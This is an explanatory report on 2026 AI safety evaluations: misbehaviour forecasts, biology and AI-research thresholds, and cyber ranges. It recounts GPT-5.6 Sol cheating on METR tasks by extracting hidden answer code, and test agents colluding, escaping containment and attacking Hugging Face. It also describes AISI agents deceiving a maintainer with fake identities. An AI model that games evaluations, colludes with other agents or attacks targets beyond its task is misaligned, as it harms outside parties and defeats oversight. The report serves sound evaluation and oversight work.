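OpenAI has used such simulations in later safety reviews. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the observed cases where GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users wanted came from deployment simulation.

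### A test with public conversations

No outside group appears to have replicated the GPT-5.4 study by October 2026. An exact replication would require OpenAI's private conversations, so OpenAI's researchers also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had agreed to release their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

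For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. The rates of misbehaviour in the new replies, measured in 19 categories, correlated with the real rates at .65. About 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones, which is close enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one but not to forecast a modest change.

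A buyer would care more about which model misbehaves least. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the WildChat ranking and the ranking by actual misbehaviour correlated at .57 on average. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These results make WildChat useful as a first check but a weak basis for choosing a model.

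The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT, so predictions for coding agents might be even worse.

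Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had private doubts.

### Agreement with the Petri audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight.

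For the 11 models in both rankings, the correlation was .973, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Moving a single model two places would produce a difference of that size. This close agreement is surprising because WildChat consists of ordinary requests, and 3% of the sampled conversations contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement, and do not know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

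The second explanation seems safer to assume until someone compares the rankings on Petri's most serious behaviours alone. The models' age might also explain part of the agreement. Newer models tended to do better under both methods, and two tests of quite different qualities could produce similar rankings if both qualities had improved over time.

An OpenAI model may also judge other OpenAI models too leniently. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another developer would be a better check.

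### What the forecasts cannot cover

The GPT-5.4 study used the same graders before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable but hides the graders' errors. If the graders missed half of all lies both times, the study might forecast 100 lies per 100,000 replies and later find 100, when there had really been 200. Some categories also depend on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, so a model that stopped doing so would appear more honest in both the forecast and the later measurement.

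The real rates exclude business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products. They also exclude temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The accuracy of the chat forecasts is therefore weak evidence about agents. It may also be weak evidence about people with something to hide, who have more reason to keep their conversations out of OpenAI's data.

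OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a model would still misbehave about 5,000 times in a billion replies. A catastrophic failure that happened once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If the simulation found no such failures, the 95% upper bound on their rate would still be about three per million conversations.

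Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. If 1% of conversations involve dangerous requests and researchers draw half their sample from that group, they would see failures of that kind 50 times as often, and could divide by 50 to estimate the real rate. This works only if they know which kinds of conversation are risky. It would not help with harm that depends on an ability the older model lacked, because that model's users may never have made requests that call for it. OpenAI therefore recommends using simulation alongside deliberate attacks on the model and tests for particular dangers.

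## Danger thresholds for biology and automated AI research

People very rarely ask a model to help them build a biological weapon, so developers test directly whether it could help. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is reached when a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

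### How developers judge a threshold

A developer has to define the danger, choose tests for it, get the model's best performance on them, infer whether the model has crossed the line, and decide on safeguards. Each step can go wrong in either direction:

| Step | How a developer could miss a danger | How a developer could raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Define the danger | The definition covers novices, but the model mainly helps trained biologists | "Meaningful help" includes facts from any textbook |
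| Choose tests | The tests omit a skill that attackers lack and the model has | The tests reward knowledge that is little use in a laboratory |
| Get the best performance | Testers give the model too little time or the wrong tools | The model finds the answers online |
| Infer whether it crosses the line | The pass mark is too high | The pass mark is too low |
| Decide on safeguards | Attackers can get round them | They block legitimate research |

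Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance during testing. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse, since refusals would hide what the model knows. They may also train it further or give it tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how easily elicitation can fail. While SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing the agent, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. It then did worse than o3, an older model, on some biology questions. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompts or longer runs might reveal more capability.

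Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. An agent that looks up the answer to a reasoning problem gets a high score without doing the reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the highest score any version of the model reached on each biology test. This makes Anthropic less likely to miss a danger, but the best of several scores is usually partly due to luck.

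The developer then has to draw a conclusion about the threshold from the results. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold. Every model that has crossed it would beat human experts on a written test, but so would half of the models that have not. If the new model loses to the experts, the developer can rule out that it has crossed the threshold. If it beats them, the chance that it has crossed rises only to one in three (.2 / (.2 + .8 × .5)). The developer then "cannot rule out" that the model is dangerous, which is a much weaker claim than that it has crossed the threshold. A one-in-three chance may still be ample reason for safeguards.

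### From virology questions to laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about practical problems in virology experiments, and many of its questions include images. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 59%, while human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic considers any score at or above the expert average notable, and several of its earlier models had also reached that level. Anthropic can therefore no longer use the test to rule out danger from these models.

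The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) interprets it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. The model in that report answered only the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in the full benchmark, so its score is not comparable with Anthropic's.

To carry out a real attack with help from a model that scores high on the VCT, a novice would still have to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers, carry out the correct instructions by hand, obtain the materials and release something that spreads or kills. Researchers cannot ethically test this whole sequence, but they can test whether novices do better at harmless laboratory work with a model's help, which is a much closer proxy for a real attack than a written exam.

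### A randomised trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests.

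The participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model.

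Only four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The success rate with models was .79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from .24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% to succeed without models and 40% with them. With a success rate of only 6.6% without models, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

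Other results were more favourable to the models. Of the people who had models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and a large benefit.

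A modest gain per task could matter more over a long project. If three tasks all had to succeed and the 1.42-fold gain on each multiplied, the chance of finishing would be 2.9 times as high (1.42³). The trial showed no evidence of this compounding, since the same analysis estimated only a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

The trial does not establish that the models were safe. It could easily have missed a large effect. An attacker might also have more time, experience with AI or determination than a paid volunteer. For example, 40% of the participants given models never uploaded an image for analysis. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use might not have helped.

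The trial does not establish danger either. Its tasks were separate and sometimes simplified, and participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain restricted materials, so someone who could complete every task would still be far from producing a weapon.

A VCT score is poor evidence of how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. The researchers had chosen models that did well on benchmarks including the VCT, yet those models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors an expert might have noticed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

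Models have also improved since the trial. The participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended. Choosing DNA sequences is done on a computer, so a better model might remove that obstacle but help less with someone contaminating the cells. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer sequence errors, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Anyone who cites the 1.42 figure as the uplift from a 2026 model assumes that these improvements make no difference in the laboratory.

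### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while the trial was still under way. OpenAI stated that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High capability anyway. The test results were mixed:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments | Above the human average of 40%, as was the older GPT-4o |
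| 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Below the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists |
| Questions on knowledge that usually comes from experience | Above 63%, the mark of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Ten very hard biology questions requiring literature searches | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |

The last comparison favours the agent, because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong.

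OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. The experts thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. On this evidence, the agent seems more dangerous when used by trained people than by the novices in OpenAI's definition.

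OpenAI based its decision mainly on the trend. Its previous models had been close to the threshold, and it argued that several small improvements could together push a model over it. This precaution is sensible because a developer who looked only at the latest improvement might find each one too small to matter. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI used the same reasoning for the thinking version of GPT-5.

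OpenAI made a stronger claim about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training for biology. It reported that the model's results on biological and chemical evaluations met its threshold for High but fell below Critical, the next level up. Concluding from these results that novices could do more harm with the model requires a further inference.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

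Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

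Anthropic treats CB-1 much as OpenAI treats High. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. It has since treated several models as having CB-1 capabilities, while acknowledging that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model does. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 this way because the model was broadly more capable than earlier models it had treated the same way. It went further with Claude Mythos 5.1, judging that the model does have CB-1 capabilities.

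The CB-1 tests of Opus 5 included two long tasks in which an agent worked through steps in acquiring a virus. Anthropic considered scores above .80 notable, and the model scored .802 and .872. Another test asked the model to design DNA that would get past gene-synthesis companies' checks. It succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens, while even Anthropic's lower level of concern required all 10. The .802 score would have fallen below a slightly higher threshold, and Anthropic does not show that real danger changes at .80. The exact threshold hardly mattered in this case, because the safeguards would have applied anyway.

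The CB-2 judgement matters more because Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed that threshold. In one test, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an unknown function and then design better ones. Anthropic compared it with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The model's average score beat the group's 75th percentile on both parts, but did not beat the best person. Anthropic calls this kind of skill necessary but insufficient for designing new biological threats.

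Anthropic put more weight on a longer trial that resembled a research project. It gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Anthropic ran the trial twice with an early version of Opus 5. The model delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5, which it had already judged to be below CB-2.

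The longer trial revealed weaknesses that the short tests missed. But it consisted of only three runs, and the failures may be due to poor elicitation. CB-2 is defined in terms of a well-resourced team using the model, and such a team could notice that the model was stuck and tell it to move on. The conclusion also depends on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5, so if Anthropic was wrong about that model, it could be wrong about Opus 5 for the same reason.

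The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, asks why Claude Fable 5, the general-access counterpart of Mythos 5, needs stricter biology classifiers than Opus 5, which did slightly better on virology. Anthropic's answer was that Opus 5 had these other weaknesses. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 again treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

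### METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol

Developers also have thresholds for automated AI research, because a model that could do researchers' work might speed up AI development so much that safety measures couldn't keep pace. METR, a nonprofit research group, provides one of the main measures, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it is not how long the model can run.

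METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer. It then fits a curve much like those of item response theory, with task length in place of difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs to finish the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model has a 50% chance at an eight-hour task and an 86% chance at a one-hour task.

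When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates, depending on how it scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|
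| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The model could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | The remaining tasks are a fair sample |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Finding a loophole shows the same ability as doing the task |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The difference grows when METR fits a curve to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to half, because METR has few tasks long enough to locate that point for a strong model.

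None of the three assumptions is safe. A model may cheat on a task it could have completed honestly, and that attempt then shows its disposition but not its capability. METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

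That conclusion is plausible, but the time horizon adds little support for it. The measure was more informative for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model whose horizon METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes. A model that fails half of such short tasks is unlikely to replace a research team. A long horizon would not prove that a model could replace one, because research also involves choosing questions and recognising bad ideas, which automatically scored coding tasks may not test.

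OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review covered confidential information and did not change the post's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information and advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Anthropic's test of a doubled pace

Anthropic looks inside the company for the effects of automated research. It concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. It reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 in September.

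A doubled pace of progress indicates the danger much more directly than success at coding tasks does, but it is harder to measure. New staff and more computing power also speed up research, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. The doubling must also be "sustained", so Anthropic can confirm it only after working at that pace for a while. METR can run its tests before release, though they measure the danger less directly.

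Individual researchers can become much more productive without doubling the pace of research. *Section 2*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, mentions a roughly fourfold productivity gain that did not speed up progress by as much. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the project still takes 62.5% as long (0.5 + 0.5/4), so it runs only 1.6 times as fast. Coding would need to take two-thirds of the original time for the whole project to run twice as fast.

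thezvi objects that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are saturated and that the company now relies on "vibes". The criticism is partly fair, since outsiders cannot check a judgement about whether a model could replace a senior engineer. But going back to saturated tests would not help. The company could publish how it measures the pace of progress and let outside researchers examine the data. Outside testing of Opus 5.5 agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about AI research, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the groups that tested the model before release.

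### Precaution and moving the line

The case for precaution is that failing to safeguard a dangerous model would do far more harm than safeguarding a harmless one. Suppose safeguards do 1 unit of harm if the model is harmless and prevent 50 units if it is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance of danger exceeds about 2%, so a developer should not wait for proof. *Risky Business*, from the security organisation NTI, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

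As a precaution, Anthropic committed to writing sabotage risk reports that meet the standard of its AI R&D-4 threshold for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed that threshold. It said it wanted to avoid relying on difficult and subjective assessments of capability.

Needless safeguards also do harm. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Anthropic still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the safeguards had been stopping a lot of harmless work, including biology that could save lives.

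Critics object that companies set their own danger thresholds. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, mainly to criticise military uses of AI. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He held that engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken that decision away from the public.

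A nuclear regulator can compare an estimated death rate with Starr's limit, but no similar calculation shows whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. The death toll from AI-assisted attacks would be very hard to estimate, so a numerical limit might only look precise. A legislature could still decide what evidence a developer must produce and who should judge it, rather than leaving the decision to the company alone.

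The objection is weaker where a company already applies safeguards because it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic does this for CB-1, so the protections could stay the same even if it moved the CB-1 threshold. The objection is stronger for CB-2 and AI research, where Anthropic has concluded that its models fall below the thresholds. Doubt about those thresholds can leave a model without the protections that crossing them would require.

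Companies do revise these thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated ones for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. If a threshold's definition changes between two models, "not crossed" may mean something different for each. A revision may still correct a poor definition, and companies should be free to make one when they learn more about a danger. Anthropic could make its judgements easier to compare by testing the same model against the old and new definitions and publishing both results.

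## Cyber tests and the unauthorised intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By then, testers knew a good deal about what such models could do when told to attack a network, but much less about whether they would attack one that was off limits.

### Attacking a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build for practice attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges because its shorter exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

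In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is useful for comparing weaker models that never finish, which would all score zero if only full completions counted.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models this close together. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts each would still produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before,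 in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results measure capability. AISI told the models to attack and gave them access to the network, so a success does not show what a model would do without such an order. The range could also overstate or understate that capability. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made it easier than many real targets. But Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, so more computing might have produced more successes. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

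Such conclusions also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level

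OpenAI rates dangerous cyber capabilities as High or, above that, Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

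On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. As with the biology thresholds, this was a reason for precautions, although the model had not yet been shown to have those capabilities. OpenAI kept testing Astra but paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level.

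Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the score might be contaminated, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it developed working attacks on both.

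The expert assessments are the strongest part of this evidence because they come closest to the definition of Critical, but the definition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI describes assessments of only two. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside company Irregular, also reports a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

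AISI published a further check in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a better-protected range in which AISI had planted no route for the attacker to find. The models received an objective and no other guidance, much as in the part of OpenAI's definition about general goals. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the results:

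| Model | Runs in which it took over the network |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to completion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

The range therefore separates GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol just as OpenAI's levels do. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its success rate on this network is above 78%, at 95% confidence. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

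Zero Energy was still easier than it should have been. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, some standard protections were off, and no security staff were there to respond. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

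### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion grew out of another capability test, ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must turn a particular software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

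OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in early July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July and compromised parts of the company's live systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests on 20 July.

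Two models took part. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal research model carried out most of the activity. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers, played a smaller part.

Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task ((.93 / 198) / (.07 / 700)). Being blocked from their goal is probably not the only reason agents discussed these tasks, because agents with easier tasks could finish and stop before they found the board.

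Early reports, such as one in Fortune (2026), said the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR inferred that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce flags without doing the tasks. They believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they did not use it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Stolen answers would not have helped the agents avoid the disqualification they feared, but details of the scorer might have. OpenAI's report, published on the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions.

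METR's account explains more of what the agents did and draws on the full set of messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. But METR's staff had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also could not run the research model themselves, so they could not test whether it would have left Hugging Face alone if it had different beliefs about the scorer. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free and could remove non-public information from the report.

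The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, mostly because they thought it would help the other agents. An agent like this might answer a questionnaire about the limits of its authority entirely correctly.

How common the behaviour was depends on which agents one counts. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined in. A test that ran each agent alone would have missed this. Calculations from a clean test usually assume that trials are independent, but here one agent's discovery changed the behaviour of hundreds.

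Testing agents one at a time can also understate their capability. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, partly because some agents ruined their own chances on a task to gather information for the others.

### The evidence before the intrusion

In June, METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often, and OpenAI's deployment simulations had shown it going beyond what users wanted. Someone who read these published findings could reasonably have expected Sol to break the rules of a difficult test, but the findings included no estimate of the chance that it would help to attack another company. The research model did most of the damage, but OpenAI had no release of it to justify and so no reason to publish a safety assessment.

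The more specific warnings came from OpenAI's own training and test runs. In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages and reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service in ways OpenAI had not intended. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of that service, so it took the service offline and tightened its rules. It resumed cyber tests two days later.

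Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response. The US Navy's accurate records of lapsed certifications likewise did not lead to action. OpenAI later reviewed the research model's training and found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more frequent during one run, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them.

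This suggests that training records can predict an agent's misconduct better than a published safety score does. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's reviewers already knew what to search for. To judge how reliable these warning signs are, they would also need to count the training runs that showed the same signs but led to nothing serious.

### From an evaluation to deployment

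No customer was using the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the intrusion cannot show how often agents will attack other systems while working for customers. OpenAI calls it an outlier caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI's products also have safeguards that the test lacked. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions used in its products could reduce attempts to compromise forbidden systems more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked.

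These experiments support OpenAI's claim that the same models would behave much better in its products. But OpenAI ran them itself, after it knew what the safeguards had to catch. A hundredfold reduction can also still leave a noticeable risk. OpenAI later built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting but forbidden targets. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs. If the safeguards cut that rate by a factor of 100, Sol would still go after them in about one run in 180. Few customers set tasks like these, so the rate across all use would be far lower.

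The intrusion does show that agents can pursue a goal so persistently that they attack an outside company without being told to. It also did damage before any decision about releasing the main model. Developers therefore need to forecast how agents will behave during training and testing, and a test run only to approve a release comes too late for that.

### Testing whether agents stay within scope

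A few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, AISI had its own incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

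AISI's figures imply this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 oversteps. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused what it had left. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. But agents overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

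It is also debatable whether the agents broke a clear rule. They were told which networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but OpenAI points out that the instructions didn't explain how they could use the open internet. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber safeguards attacked real targets. That is a fair criticism of AISI's precautions, but internet access only made the attacks possible, and five of the seven models never used it to attack real targets. Some of them may have been less capable, and others more inclined to stay within their task.

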